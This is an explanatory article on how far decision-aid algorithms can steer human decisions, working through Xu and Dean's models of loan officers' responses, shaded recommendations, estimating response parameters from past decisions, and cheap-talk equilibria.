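# Limits on how far decision-aid algorithms can steer human decisions

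## What does it mean for a decision aid to influence a decision?

A decision aid is an algorithm that gives a recommendation to a person who makes the final decision and is free to ignore it. Courts use decision aids to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a trial date, and lenders use them to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay. In *Decision-aid or Controller?*, Xu and Dean (2023) asked how far an algorithm can shape the outcome through recommendations alone, and which traits of the human make that possible. Most technical work on decision aids had focused on making recommendations accurate or fair. Xu and Dean studied how recommendations affect decisions, partly because good recommendations had often changed little. In one experiment they cite, clinicians who saw machine-learning recommendations chose antidepressants no more accurately than clinicians who didn't.

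Suppose a lender has data about a loan applicant, such as income and credit history. An algorithm uses the data to estimate that the applicant has a 0.8 chance of repaying, then shows a loan officer a number as its recommendation. The officer looks at that number and some part of the applicant's file, then sets the terms. Xu and Dean write *m* for the ideal decision (the one the algorithm's designer wants), *n* for the recommendation and *y* for the officer's final decision. All three run from 0 to 1, so an interest rate, for example, can be expressed as the repayment probability that would justify it.

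In this file *m* is 0.8, and if the algorithm reports its own estimate, *n* is also 0.8. The officer in Xu and Dean's example is too cautious about high probabilities and offers terms that suit an applicant with a 0.67 chance, so *y* is 0.67. If the screen had shown 0.94, *y* would have been 0.8. The 0.94 is a shaded recommendation, meaning a number moved away from the algorithm's best estimate to shift the decision. The officer's response function is the rule that determines *y* from *n* and the facts the officer sees.

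Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China. Its AI model uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend approval or denial, an amount, an interest rate and a term. A loan officer then meets the applicant online for about 30 minutes and decides. The model had recommended denying 61% of the loans that officers approved. In newer figures from the same study (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the model recommended an average interest rate of 18.15%, and officers set an average rate of 14.51%.

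### Influence, accuracy and trust

A model's influence is how much changing its recommendation would change the final decision. Those gaps don't measure this, because the lender's records show each file under only one recommendation. An officer who charged 14.5% after seeing a recommendation of 18% might have charged 12% after seeing 15%, which would mean the model had a strong influence. But the officer might also have charged 14.5% regardless of the recommendation, in which case the model had no influence.

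Measuring influence requires a comparison. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 employed adults in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products. They then randomly showed each person either an aggressive or a conservative AI-generated portfolio and let everyone revise their choices. On a scale from the conservative portfolio (0) to the aggressive one (1), the two groups' final portfolios were 0.37 apart on average, meaning that about 37% of the difference in advice carried over into their choices.

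The aggressive advice led people to take more risk for a higher expected return, but it made no detectable difference to the Sharpe ratio, a standard measure of return per unit of risk. An aid can have a good deal of influence on decisions without being accurate, and the reverse is also possible.

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, measured both in one experiment. Online workers estimated the risk of default on real loans, some with an algorithm's score in front of them and some without. Accuracy came from the Brier score, here 1 minus the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so that higher is better. Unaided workers averaged 0.757, workers who saw the score 0.802, and the algorithm alone 0.823. For influence, Green and Chen used a different formula:

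influence = (*p* − *b*) / (*r* − *b*)

Here *p* is the forecast of a worker who saw the score, *b* is the average forecast for the same case among workers who did not, and *r* is the algorithm's forecast. A value of 0 means the worker ignored the score, and 1 means the worker adopted it.

Green and Chen tested five ways of presenting the aid's score in each of two tasks, lending and pretrial release. The aid improved the average forecast, but people relied on the score more where it was more accurate in only one of the ten combinations, and in three they relied on it less. Its influence also differed by race. When the pretrial score was higher than people's unaided estimates and appeared as a plain number, its influence was 0.50 for black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants.

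Trust is an attitude, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to an advisor, while reliance is what people do with the advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) takes this distinction from earlier research. Someone may distrust a system and still have to rely on it, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Other factors can also affect reliance, including workload, time constraints, perceived risk and self-confidence, according to a survey of more than 100 papers by Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*. A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence about influence.

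A high rate of agreement between an officer and an algorithm does not by itself show influence, since the officer might have reached the same answer alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when their initial answers differ. Suppose an officer and an algorithm would independently agree on 80 files out of 100, and the officer switches to the algorithm's answer on 5 of the remaining 20. They end up agreeing on 85 files, but reliance is 5 out of 20, or 25%.

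### Misreading and misalignment

The officer who saw 0.8 and decided as if it were 0.67 may have misread the number. People tend to treat large probabilities as smaller than they are and small ones as larger. An officer with this habit lends too cautiously to strong applicants, even if they want what the bank wants. Or the officer may have understood the number and preferred stricter terms for this kind of applicant. This second case is misalignment, in which the designer and the decision-maker want different things given the same facts.

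You can't tell from one decision whether an officer misread the algorithm's output or was misaligned with the bank. A series of decisions can help, because the two produce different patterns of error in Xu and Dean's model. An officer who misreads turns 0.8 into 0.67 and, by the same formula, 0.2 into 0.33, so the errors go in opposite directions at the two ends of the scale. A misaligned officer leans the same way for everyone in a group. For example, a loan officer who believes that women should get more loans treats every woman's application more generously than the bank would. Real officers may do both.

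This distinction affects what a shaded recommendation does. If the officer misreads the recommendation, 0.94 leads to the decision the officer meant to make, and the officer might welcome the correction even though the number is false. If the officer wants something different from the designer, the same 0.94 leads to the designer's preferred decision without the officer's knowledge. Sometimes the designer has the better case, as in Xu and Dean's examples of a loan manager who is unjustifiably lenient to applicants of the manager's own racial group and a hiring manager who disregards the firm's affirmative action mandate. But a bank could use the same technique against an officer whose caution protects borrowers from debts they cannot repay, because the "ideal decision" is ideal only to the designer.

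The Zhejiang lender's files show signs of both kinds of departure. Chen and colleagues compared the profit on each loan with an estimate of what the model's terms would have earned. Relative to that estimate, officers did worse by about 0.2% of the loan amount in the busiest hours, which the researchers took as a sign of mental fatigue. They did worse by about 1% of the loan amount when officer and borrower came from the same home town, which suggests a conflict of aims. These are correlations, and the researchers inferred both fatigue and favouritism from indirect signs. Officers also departed from the model for the better reason that they had learned something useful in the meeting. Xu and Dean set that possibility aside by assuming that the officer knows nothing the algorithm does not.

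### Beliefs, odds and the weight of advice

When a recommendation works by changing what the officer believes, probability theory provides a standard for how much those beliefs should change. Bayes' rule connects the officer's probability before seeing the recommendation (the prior) to their probability afterwards (the posterior).

Suppose an officer thinks that half of all applicants like this one repay, and that the algorithm simply marks files green or red. It gives a green mark to 80% of the applicants who go on to repay and to 20% of those who default. Out of 100 such applicants, 50 will repay, and 40 of these get a green mark. The other 50 will default, and 10 of these get one too. So 40 of the 50 green files belong to people who repay, and the posterior after a green mark is 0.8:

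P(repay | green) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

An officer with a prior of 0.2 would reach only 0.5 after seeing the same green mark. People with different priors can rightly draw different conclusions from the same recommendation, so a final decision that differs from the recommendation does not prove a mistake. Guo and colleagues use an ideal reader who applies Bayes' rule in this way as their benchmark. This lets them distinguish the loss caused by following the AI too often or too rarely from the loss caused by following it in the wrong cases.

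The arithmetic is simpler in log odds. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio.

| Probability | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1 to 4 | −1.39 |
| 0.50 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.67 | 2 to 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
| 0.94 | 16 to 1 | 2.77 |

A green mark is four times as likely for a repayer as for a defaulter, so it multiplies the odds by 4, which adds 1.39 to the log odds whatever the prior. This moves a prior of 0.2 to 0.5, and a prior of 0.5 to 0.8. Xu and Dean's cautious officer can also be understood on this scale, because the officer's response function halves the log odds of the recommendation. If the screen shows 0.8, which has log odds of 1.39, the officer reaches log odds of 0.69, or a probability of 0.67. For the officer to reach 0.8, the screen has to show log odds of 2.77, which is the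 0.94 in the example. An officer who began at 0.5 and stopped at 0.67 after a green mark would be updating conservatively, moving only part of the way from the prior to the correct posterior of 0.8.

Psychologists usually measure the movement itself, with a quantity called the weight of advice. A person gives an estimate, sees the advice and gives a final estimate:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

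An officer who starts with an estimate of 0.5, sees advice of 0.8 and settles on 0.6 has moved a third of the way towards the advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. The description alone therefore matters a good deal, and people tend to give their own first answer more weight than the advice.

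People may use a mixture of strategies even when the mean weight on advice suggests that they all blend it with their own number, as *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* notes, citing earlier work by Soll and Larrick. A mean of 0.3, for example, could come from seven people who ignore the advice and three who adopt it outright. In the pension experiment of Choi and colleagues, 19% of participants changed nothing, while those who did revise moved about halfway to the advice on average.

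Weight of advice can also overstate influence. It compares people's final answers with their own earlier ones, so a change they would have made without the advice counts as following it if it moves toward the advice. The 37% pass-through in the pension study avoids this problem because both groups had the same chance to reconsider and only the advice differed.

### What counts as only a recommendation

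A lender can also influence an officer's decisions without giving advice, by paying for approvals, penalising defaults or ruling out certain loans. In July 2024 the Zhejiang lender began to count the default rate of approved loans explicitly when it evaluated its officers. Chen and colleagues found that the profit shortfall on loans between people from the same home town fell from about 1.6% of the loan amount in the first half of the year to 0.3% in the second. Other things may also have changed over the year. Unlike advice, though, a new evaluation rule changes what the officer stands to gain or lose.

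Defaults are similar to recommendations, but Green and Chen treated the two separately. One version of their form was pre-filled with the algorithm's answer, and another only displayed the number. Some institutions go further and require judges to justify any departure from the score, which makes disagreeing take more effort. Xu and Dean's question concerns only the recommendation, so it excludes payments, penalties, pre-filled answers and restricted options.

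"Only a recommendation" can describe three situations. In the first, the officer reacts to numbers by fixed habit, so the designer can display any value of *n* between 0 and 1 and count on the same response to it every time. In the second, the officer suspects that the designer shades the numbers. Economists call such a number cheap talk, meaning communication that is free to send, unverifiable and non-binding, and the officer may not take a 0.94 at face value from a bank that profits from generous lending. In the third, called commitment, the designer fixes the reporting rule in advance and tells the officer what it is. The bank might announce, for example, that green covers every applicant above 0.7. The officer then knows exactly what green means, although the bank still chose the cutoff. The limit on influence differs across these situations, so a claim about what decision aids can or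 cannot do to people means little unless it specifies which situation it covers.

Xu and Dean analyze the cases of fixed habit and suspicion under idealized conditions. They assume that the algorithm identifies the ideal decision exactly for every file, the officer has no private information, and the recommendation can take any value on the scale. They suggest treating their results as a "fundamental limit", a benchmark for what is possible before noise and uncertainty are considered. The benchmark applies both to how much human bias an aid could correct and to how far a designer could impose their own preferences through an officer who still answers for the decision, which Xu and Dean call "accountability laundering".

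## How far can advice move a person who reacts in a fixed way?

Suppose a loan officer always reacts the same way to the same number, *n*, and the same facts. Xu and Dean write this officer's response function as *y* = *g*(*n*, *x*′), where *x*′ stands for the facts the officer sees or pays attention to. The algorithm uses a fuller file, *x*, and the ideal decision *m* depends on all of it. Two applicants can therefore look identical to the officer but have different ideal decisions.

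The designer has full control over a case if some recommendation *n* between 0 and 1 leads the officer to decision *m*. Xu and Dean's Proposition 3.2 states that this happens exactly when *m* lies in the range of the response function. The range is the set of decisions the officer would make as *n* runs from 0 to 1 while the visible facts stay the same. If this range covers the whole scale, the designer has full control whatever *m* is.

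The proposition nearly restates the definition, and its proof takes only a few lines. If a recommendation produces the ideal decision, then that decision is among those that recommendations can produce. The proposition does not establish how wide a real officer's range of decisions is. The limit on influence therefore depends on how real people respond to recommendations and on which decisions a designer wants from them.

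A narrow range of decisions does not always limit the designer. Xu and Dean imagine a judge who sees only the type of crime and considers only harsh sentences for murder. A designer who wants a harsh sentence for every murder defendant has full control over this judge. But if something else in one defendant's file made a light sentence ideal, no recommendation could get the judge to give one.

### A straight line in log odds

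Xu and Dean's main example is a response function that the psychologists Gonzalez and Wu proposed in 1999 to describe how people perceive probabilities:

*y* = δ*n*^γ / (δ*n*^γ + (1 − *n*)^γ)

The formula is simpler in log odds. If logit *p* stands for the log odds of *p*, it becomes a straight line:

logit *y* = log δ + γ × logit *n*

The slope γ describes how sharply a person distinguishes between intermediate probabilities. When γ and δ are both 1, the officer takes every number at face value. As γ falls, the officer's decisions bunch together and respond less to the recommendation. Xu and Dean compare the extreme case to a child who understands "certainly will" and "certainly will not" and treats everything else as "maybe". Experts betting in their own field have a γ close to 1.

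The other parameter, δ, raises or lowers all of a person's decisions. It depends on the visible facts, so it can be higher for one group of applicants than for another, while γ is the same for everyone.

To find the recommendation that produces the ideal decision, the designer sets *y* equal to *m* and solves for *n*:

logit *n* = (logit *m* − log δ) / γ

The cautious loan officer in the earlier example turns 0.8 into 0.67 and has to see 0.94 to reach 0.8. This officer takes the square root of the odds, which corresponds to a γ of 0.5 and a δ of 1.

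Xu and Dean also describe a judge who decides on pretrial release, sees only the defendant's sex, and is more lenient to women. If the ideal decision is 0.4 for both a woman and a man, the algorithm has to show 0.27 for the woman and 0.64 for the man. These numbers differ by 1.57 in log odds, which by the formula is the difference in log δ divided by γ. The less the judge responds to recommendations, the further apart the algorithm has to place two defendants whom the designer would treat alike.

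Xu and Dean allow that this judge may be relying on a group average rather than acting on prejudice, and they cite research from 1990 in which women were more likely than men to appear in court after release. In the model, though, *m* already reflects everything relevant about the individual defendant.

Xu and Dean show in their Proposition 3.4 that the designer has full control over anyone with this kind of response. The curve rises continuously from 0 when *n* is 0 to 1 when *n* is 1. It therefore passes through every possible decision exactly once, so exactly one recommendation produces the ideal decision. The result requires a γ above 0. Xu and Dean's definition also allows a γ of 0, but the curve is then flat and the recommendation has no effect.

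Any continuous response that runs from 0 to 1 allows full control, whatever its shape in between. Real responses may not reach those ends. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) describes the bounded log-odds model as the most quantitatively successful earlier account of how people distort probabilities, and in that model people cut off log odds at finite limits. Suppose the cautious officer treats anything above 0.9 as 0.9 and then takes the square root of the odds as before. Even a recommendation of 1 counts as odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75, so no recommendation can bring the officer to the ideal decision of 0.8.

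### When the person averages

Some people take advice by averaging it with their own view. Suppose an officer reads the file, arrives at 0.3, and then gives the algorithm's number a weight of 0.4:

*y* = 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × *n* = 0.18 + 0.4*n*

As *n* rises from 0 to 1, the decision rises from 0.18 to 0.58. If the ideal decision is 0.8, the designer can get closest by showing a 1, which leads to a decision of 0.58. The width of the reachable interval always equals the weight of advice, so when an officer gives advice a weight of 0.4, 60% of the scale is out of reach.

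A weight of 0.4 is typical. Across all the studies that Bailey and colleagues pooled, people moved 39% of the way towards the advice. When people had no particular reason to think the advisor good or bad, they moved 35% of the way on questions with an objectively correct answer and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as stock forecasts. If the officer treats repayment as an uncertain question, the highest decision that advice can produce rises to about 0.69, still short of 0.8.

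The best evidence that individuals average their own answer with the advice comes from *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*. In the experiment, 89 people estimated the proportions of blue and orange in a display, saw a machine's estimate and answered again. The researchers compared three models of each person's behaviour: a constant weight on the advice, a weight that grew as the advice got further from the person's own answer, and a weight that shrank. They focused on two phases in which the advice was accurate. The constant weight fit best for 77 people in at least one of those phases, and for 36 people in both.

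But there is more than one way to average. An officer could average log odds instead of probabilities, with the same weight of 0.4 and the same starting view of 0.3. This officer has a straight-line response with a γ of 0.4, so the designer has full control. In ordinary cases the two officers are almost impossible to tell apart:

| Recommendation | Decision if the officer averages probabilities | Decision if the officer averages log odds |
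|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.79 |

A bank whose past recommendations all fell between 0.3 and 0.8 could not in practice tell which of the two officers it employed. Yet a recommendation of 0.991 would move one officer to a decision of 0.8, while no recommendation would move the other that far. The colour experiment can't distinguish the two kinds of averaging either, because its response scale ran only from 35% to 65%, where they give nearly the same results.

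If the average of 0.4 comes from the officer adopting the recommendation outright in some files and ignoring it in others, the designer gets the ideal decision in 40% of cases and has no influence over the rest. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022) analyzes people who either keep their own answer or follow the advice exactly. Even for them, the best advice may be more or less confident than the evidence warrants, to make up for how they misjudge the advice relative to their own answer.

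### The cost of a wrong model of the person

To control the decision fully, the designer may have to recommend extreme probabilities. If γ is 0.2, the designer has to raise the odds of the ideal decision to the fifth power, so an ideal decision of 0.8 (4 to 1) requires a recommendation of about 0.999 (1,024 to 1). The bank would have to tell the officer that a borrower with a one in five chance of default is almost certain to repay.

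The format of the screen then also limits which decisions the designer can produce. A recommendation of 99% leads this officer to a decision of 0.71, and a recommendation of 100% leads to a decision of 1. If the screen shows only whole percentages, the designer cannot produce any decision between 0.71 and 1, even though full control is possible in theory.

The designer also has to know γ. The table below assumes a δ of 1 and an ideal decision of 0.8.

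| Officer's real γ | Decision if the screen shows 0.80 | Decision if the screen shows 0.94 | Recommendation that would produce 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 0.7 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

A designer who believes that γ is 0.5 shows the officer 0.94. If γ is really 1, the officer adopts 0.94 as the decision. Showing the true number would have led to exactly the decision the designer wanted, so adjusting the number caused the error.

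Shading can still help when the estimate of γ is somewhat wrong. If a designer assumes γ is 0.5, shaded advice brings the person's decision closer to the ideal, measured in log odds, than honest advice would, as long as the real γ is below two thirds. Above that, honest advice does better. For any assumed value *a*, the break-even point is 2*a*/(1 + *a*).

The same mistake can come from choosing the wrong formula, because two formulas can predict nearly the same response to an unshaded estimate but require different amounts of shading. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) shaded repayment estimates using an older weighting curve from prospect theory, with a γ of 0.71 taken from an international survey rather than from their own participants. That curve turns an unshaded 0.8 into 0.68, almost the same as the 0.67 of Xu and Dean's officer. But a person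 with that curve needs a recommendation of only 0.91 to reach 0.8, and a recommendation of 0.94 would push them to about 0.84.

An average value for γ can mislead even if the formula is right, because people differ. In *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty*, 22 people watched displays and reported the relative frequency of what they had seen. Most overestimated small frequencies and underestimated large ones, but a few did the opposite, which corresponds to a γ above 1. Such a person already exaggerates high recommendations, so the designer would have to move those recommendations towards the middle. *Probabilistic Inference* reports that the distortion varies with the task as well as the individual, so a γ measured with coloured dots may not apply to the same person's lending decisions.

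### Learning the response from past decisions

A designer can estimate γ and δ from the officer's own record instead of borrowing values. For each past file, the record contains the visible facts, the recommendation and the decision. Xu and Dean ask when these data determine γ and δ uniquely, which statisticians call identification.

Suppose two applicants looked the same to the officer. The algorithm recommended 0.5 for one of them, and the officer decided 0.6. It recommended 0.8 for the other, and the officer decided 0.75. Because the visible facts were the same, δ was also the same, and it disappears when the designer subtracts one equation from the other:

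γ = (logit 0.75 − logit 0.6) / (logit 0.8 − logit 0.5) = (1.10 − 0.41) / (1.39 − 0) = 0.5

A recommendation of 0.5 has log odds of 0, so δ is simply the odds of the first decision, 0.6, which are 1.5. The designer now knows the whole response function for applicants with these visible facts. If the ideal decision for the next such applicant is 0.8, the designer should show 0.88.

Determining γ and δ requires decisions on two different recommendations. If the record contained only the second applicant, with a recommendation of 0.8 and a decision of 0.75, it would fit a γ of 0.5 and a δ of 1.5, a γ of 1 and a δ of 0.75, or a γ of 0 and a δ of 3. The last pair describes an officer who ignores the algorithm.

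Xu and Dean's Proposition 4.1 extends this to many facts and to response functions other than the straight line. The designer knows the general form of the response but not γ or β, the list of weights that the officer gives to each visible fact. The proposition has two conditions:

- **Rank condition.** The visible facts must vary separately from one another. If every self-employed applicant in the record also rented a home, the designer could not tell which of the two facts the officer was reacting to. The decisions must also be sensitive to γ in at least one file.
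- **Independence condition.** For each file, take the effect of a small change in γ on the decision and divide it by the effect of a small change in the officer's general leniency. No weighted sum of the visible facts may reproduce the resulting list of numbers.

In the straight-line model, if δ is an exponential function of the weighted facts, the ratio in the independence condition is the log odds of the recommendation. The model then becomes a linear regression of logit *y* on the visible facts and logit *n*, and the two conditions reduce to the usual requirement that no explanatory variable is a linear combination of the others.

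Xu and Dean's Corollary 4.2 shows that the independence condition holds if the rank condition holds and the record contains two people with the same visible facts but different recommendations.

An honest algorithm can produce such a pair without experiments or altered scores. It uses information that the officer does not see, so two applicants who look alike to the officer will often have different scores. In Xu and Dean's example, a lending officer sees only an applicant's gender and a recommended credit score, and two women with different scores are enough. A lender could therefore run an honest decision aid for a year and use the records to work out how to steer its officers the following year.

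### Does the proof of identification hold?

Xu and Dean prove Proposition 4.1 in an appendix by treating the record as a map from the unknown parameters to the list of decisions they would produce. The parameters are identified if no two sets of values produce the same list. Their conditions make the map's Jacobian invertible. The Jacobian is the table of rates at which each decision changes with each parameter, and when it is invertible, any small change in the parameters changes at least one decision.

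An invertible Jacobian at a solution rules out a second solution nearby, but not one far away. *Rothenberg (1971)*, a set of notes on an econometrics article about this problem, separates local from global identification and describes the global kind as harder to prove. Ruzhansky and Sugimoto (2013) give a simple example in *On Global Inversion of Homogeneous Maps*. The map from (*x*, *y*) to (*x*² − *y*², 2*xy*) has an invertible Jacobian everywhere except at the origin, yet it sends both (1, 2) and (−1, −2) to (−3, 4).

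To get from local to global uniqueness, Xu and Dean use a theorem that goes back to Jacques Hadamard. In Ruzhansky and Sugimoto's version, the map must connect two spaces that have the same dimension and no edges, and the target must be simply connected, which means that any loop drawn in it can shrink to a point. Xu and Dean argue that their target is simply connected because it is the continuous image of a simply connected set, but this does not follow. For example, a continuous map can bend a line segment, which is simply connected, into a circle, and a loop around the circle cannot shrink to a point.

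The theorem's other requirements are also a problem. Xu and Dean restrict the parameters to closed, bounded sets, and a record normally contains many more decisions than there are parameters, so the dimensions do not match. *Global Inversion of Functions* (2014) gives a more general form of the theorem that does not need derivatives, but it still requires a simply connected target. The appendix therefore establishes local identification but does not prove the global claim for response functions in general.

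Corollary 4.2, the result for the straight-line model, is correct for recommendations strictly between 0 and 1. Xu and Dean derive it from the faulty general result, but it can be proved with algebra alone. Two files with the same visible facts and different recommendations determine γ, as in the worked example. Once γ is known, every file gives a value of δ. Since δ always rises with the weighted sum of the visible facts, and the designer knows its form, each value of δ corresponds to exactly one such sum. The rank condition then guarantees that only one set of weights fits all the sums.

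### Noise, yes-or-no decisions and changing behaviour

Two files are enough to estimate γ only if there is no noise, and real officers do not give exactly the same answer every time. If the officer's second decision in the worked example had been 0.70 instead of 0.75, the estimate of γ would have been 0.32 instead of 0.5, and the recommendation for an ideal decision of 0.8 would have been 0.96 instead of 0.88. If the second decision had been 0.80, the estimate would have been 0.71 and the recommendation 0.80.

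With more files, a designer can fit the line statistically. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020) uses a model of this kind for people who read probabilities off charts. The model includes random variation between people and allows the slope to differ by chart type. A bank that redesigned its screen might therefore have to estimate γ again. Even with a perfect estimate, the designer controls only the officer's typical response, and individual decisions still vary around it.

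Even with more data, the designer will overestimate γ if officers learn encouraging things in interviews with the same applicants whom the algorithm rates highly, because the designer will mistake the effect of the officers' own knowledge for obedience to the recommendation. Xu and Dean exclude this problem by assuming that the officer has no private information. The designer could also avoid it by varying some recommendations at random, but some officers would then see worse numbers.

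Many officers only approve or deny. Xu and Dean point out that such decisions often come from a continuous judgment and a cutoff, and that a yes-or-no outcome is easier to control but reveals less about the person. If the officer from the worked example, with a γ of 0.5 and a δ of 1.5, has a cutoff of 0.7, the officer switches from denial to approval at a recommendation of 0.71. The designer can learn that switching point from the record of approvals and denials, and needs nothing more to control the decision, but cannot use the record to separate γ from δ.

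Averaging is also less of an obstacle when the decision is yes or no. The officer who starts at 0.3 and gives advice a weight of 0.4 can never reach 0.8, because the officer's decisions stop at 0.58. But if this officer approves everyone above 0.5, any recommendation over 0.8 produces an approval. If the cutoff is 0.6, no recommendation does. The designer needs the reachable interval to extend to both sides of the cutoff, by any amount.

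If a person's reactions are noisy, each recommendation has some probability of approval, and there is no exact point at which the decision switches. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) similarly uses past decisions to estimate how likely a person is to accept the algorithm's advice in a given case. The researchers tried the method on data from simulated decision-makers.

The hardest assumption to defend is that an officer's response stays fixed once the designer starts to use it. Shading makes the displayed numbers more extreme. For the cautious officer, 0.8 becomes 0.94 and 0.2 becomes 0.06. *Context Effects in the Judgment of Visual Relative-Frequency* reports that people's judgments of frequency adapt to what they have recently seen. If officers adapt to recommendations in the same way, a 0.94 shown among other extreme numbers may have less effect than it had in the archive of unshaded recommendations,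 and the designer's estimate of γ will be out of date.

Officers may also see how their loans turn out. Of the applicants the algorithm shows at 0.94, 20% will default, while the officer would expect 6%. In *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, participants saw the right answer after every trial. They gave the advice a weight of 0.57 while it was accurate and 0.32 after the researchers made it worse. When the researchers restored its accuracy, the weight rose only to 0.46. With those weights, an officer who averages from a starting view of 0.3 would reach a decision of at most 0.70, then 0.52, then 0.62. These participants were reacting only to the size of the errors. An officer who notices that the errors all favour the bank also has reason to suspect its motives, and will then choose a response based on how they think the bank skews its numbers.

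## What happens when the person expects the advice to be shaded?

An officer who knows that a bank shades its numbers can correct for the shading, and the bank can respond by shading them further. Xu and Dean model this contest as a series of moves. Here the officer no longer misreads probabilities (γ is 1) but is more lenient than the designer (δ is above 1). With a δ of 2, the officer wants to treat every applicant as if the odds of repayment were twice as high as they are. The letter *m* now stands for the applicant's true chance of repaying, which is still the designer's ideal decision. If *m* is 0.5, the officer wants a decision of 0.67 instead of 0.5.

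At each move, one side adopts the rule that suits it best against the other side's current rule, without looking further ahead. For this applicant the moves go as follows:

| Move | Who changes their rule | Recommendation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Officer | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Designer | 1/3 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Officer | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| 4 | Designer | 1/5 | 0.50 |
| 5 | Officer | 1/5 | 0.67 |
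| 6 | Designer | 1/9 | 0.50 |

At move 1 the algorithm has to show the true odds, and the officer doubles them. At move 2 the designer halves the odds before showing them, which gives the designer full control, as long as the officer's response stays fixed. By move 3 the officer has worked out that a displayed probability of 1/3 means a true probability of 0.5, and so multiplies the displayed odds by 4 to double the true odds. The designer then divides the true odds by 4, the officer multiplies the displayed odds by 8, and so on. Whoever moved last gets the outcome they want, while the displayed recommendation falls towards 0.

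Xu and Dean describe the limit of this process as a loss of information, with the algorithm recommending 0 for everyone who is not certain to repay. Before that limit, an officer who sees the exact number can still work out the true chance of repayment. Information is lost sooner if the display rounds to whole percentages. After the designer's tenth adjustment, such a display shows 0% for every applicant with a chance of 0.8 or less.

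If a rule gives each true chance its own number, an officer who knows the rule can work backwards to the true chance and make the same decision as under an honest algorithm. The bank gains nothing from this kind of shading, and it would not follow the rule either. Once the officer reads 1/3 as 0.5, the bank can show an applicant whose true chance is 0.5 as 1/5. The officer reads that as 1/3 and makes the decision of 0.5 that the bank wants. A stable arrangement therefore has to give some applicants with different chances the same recommendation.

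### Why the officer learns only an interval

Xu and Dean next let both sides choose at once and look for an equilibrium, a pair of rules that neither side would want to change. For every applicant, the designer's recommendation must be the best available given how the officer responds, and the officer's decision must be the best given what the officer infers about the applicant from the recommendation, using Bayes' rule. Both sides know how far apart their aims are, but the officer cannot check the number.

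This is a version of the cheap-talk game that Crawford and Sobel (1982) introduced in *Strategic Information Transmission*. An informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who makes a decision that affects both. Crawford and Sobel assumed that each side has one best decision for every true state, that this decision rises with the state, and that one side's best decision is always higher than the other's. They proved that every equilibrium divides the range of states into a finite number of intervals, and that the receiver learns only which interval the true state falls in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the original proof and gave a corrected proof of the same theorem.

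The number of intervals is finite because the officer's decisions in equilibrium can't be arbitrarily close together. When an applicant is on the boundary between two neighbouring decisions, the designer is indifferent between them, so the designer's ideal decision for that applicant lies between the two. The officer's ideal for that applicant also lies between them, because the officer chose the lower decision for weaker applicants and the higher one for stronger applicants. The two decisions must therefore be at least as far apart as the two ideals. If the designer's and officer's ideals always differ by at least 0.05, a scale of length 1 has room for at most 21 decisions, and usually far fewer.

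An equilibrium exists for every number of intervals from one up to the maximum. In the one-interval equilibrium, called babbling, the recommendation has nothing to do with the applicant, and the officer ignores it. Babbling is always an equilibrium, however closely the two sides agree, because the bank has no reason to make its recommendations informative if the officer ignores them, and the officer has no reason to follow uninformative ones.

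The bank could display a number drawn at random from the right interval, to two decimal places, instead of the interval itself. An officer who understood the arrangement would treat every number in that interval alike. Xu and Dean observe that real decision aids do often report a range.

### A worked example

Suppose every value of *m* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The designer wants a decision of *m* and the officer wants *m* + 0.05. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the actual decision and the one it wants.

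An officer who learns only that *m* lies in some interval chooses the midpoint plus 0.05. Take two neighbouring intervals, one from *r* to *s* and the next from *s* to *t*. If *m* is exactly *s*, the designer must be indifferent between the two decisions, so *s* lies halfway between them:

*s* = ½ × [(*r* + *s*)/2 + 0.05 + (*s* + *t*)/2 + 0.05]

This rearranges to

*t* − *s* = (*s* − *r*) − 0.2

Each interval is therefore 0.2 shorter than the one below it. If there are three intervals, their lengths add up to 1 only if the lowest is 0.533 long, which gives this equilibrium:

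| True chance of repaying | Officer's decision |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.533 | 0.317 |
| 0.533 to 0.867 | 0.75 |
| 0.867 to 1 | 0.983 |

A fourth interval would need a negative length, so three is the maximum. The intervals are shortest at the top because the designer wants lower decisions than the officer does. A high recommendation goes against the designer's preference, so the officer finds it easier to believe.

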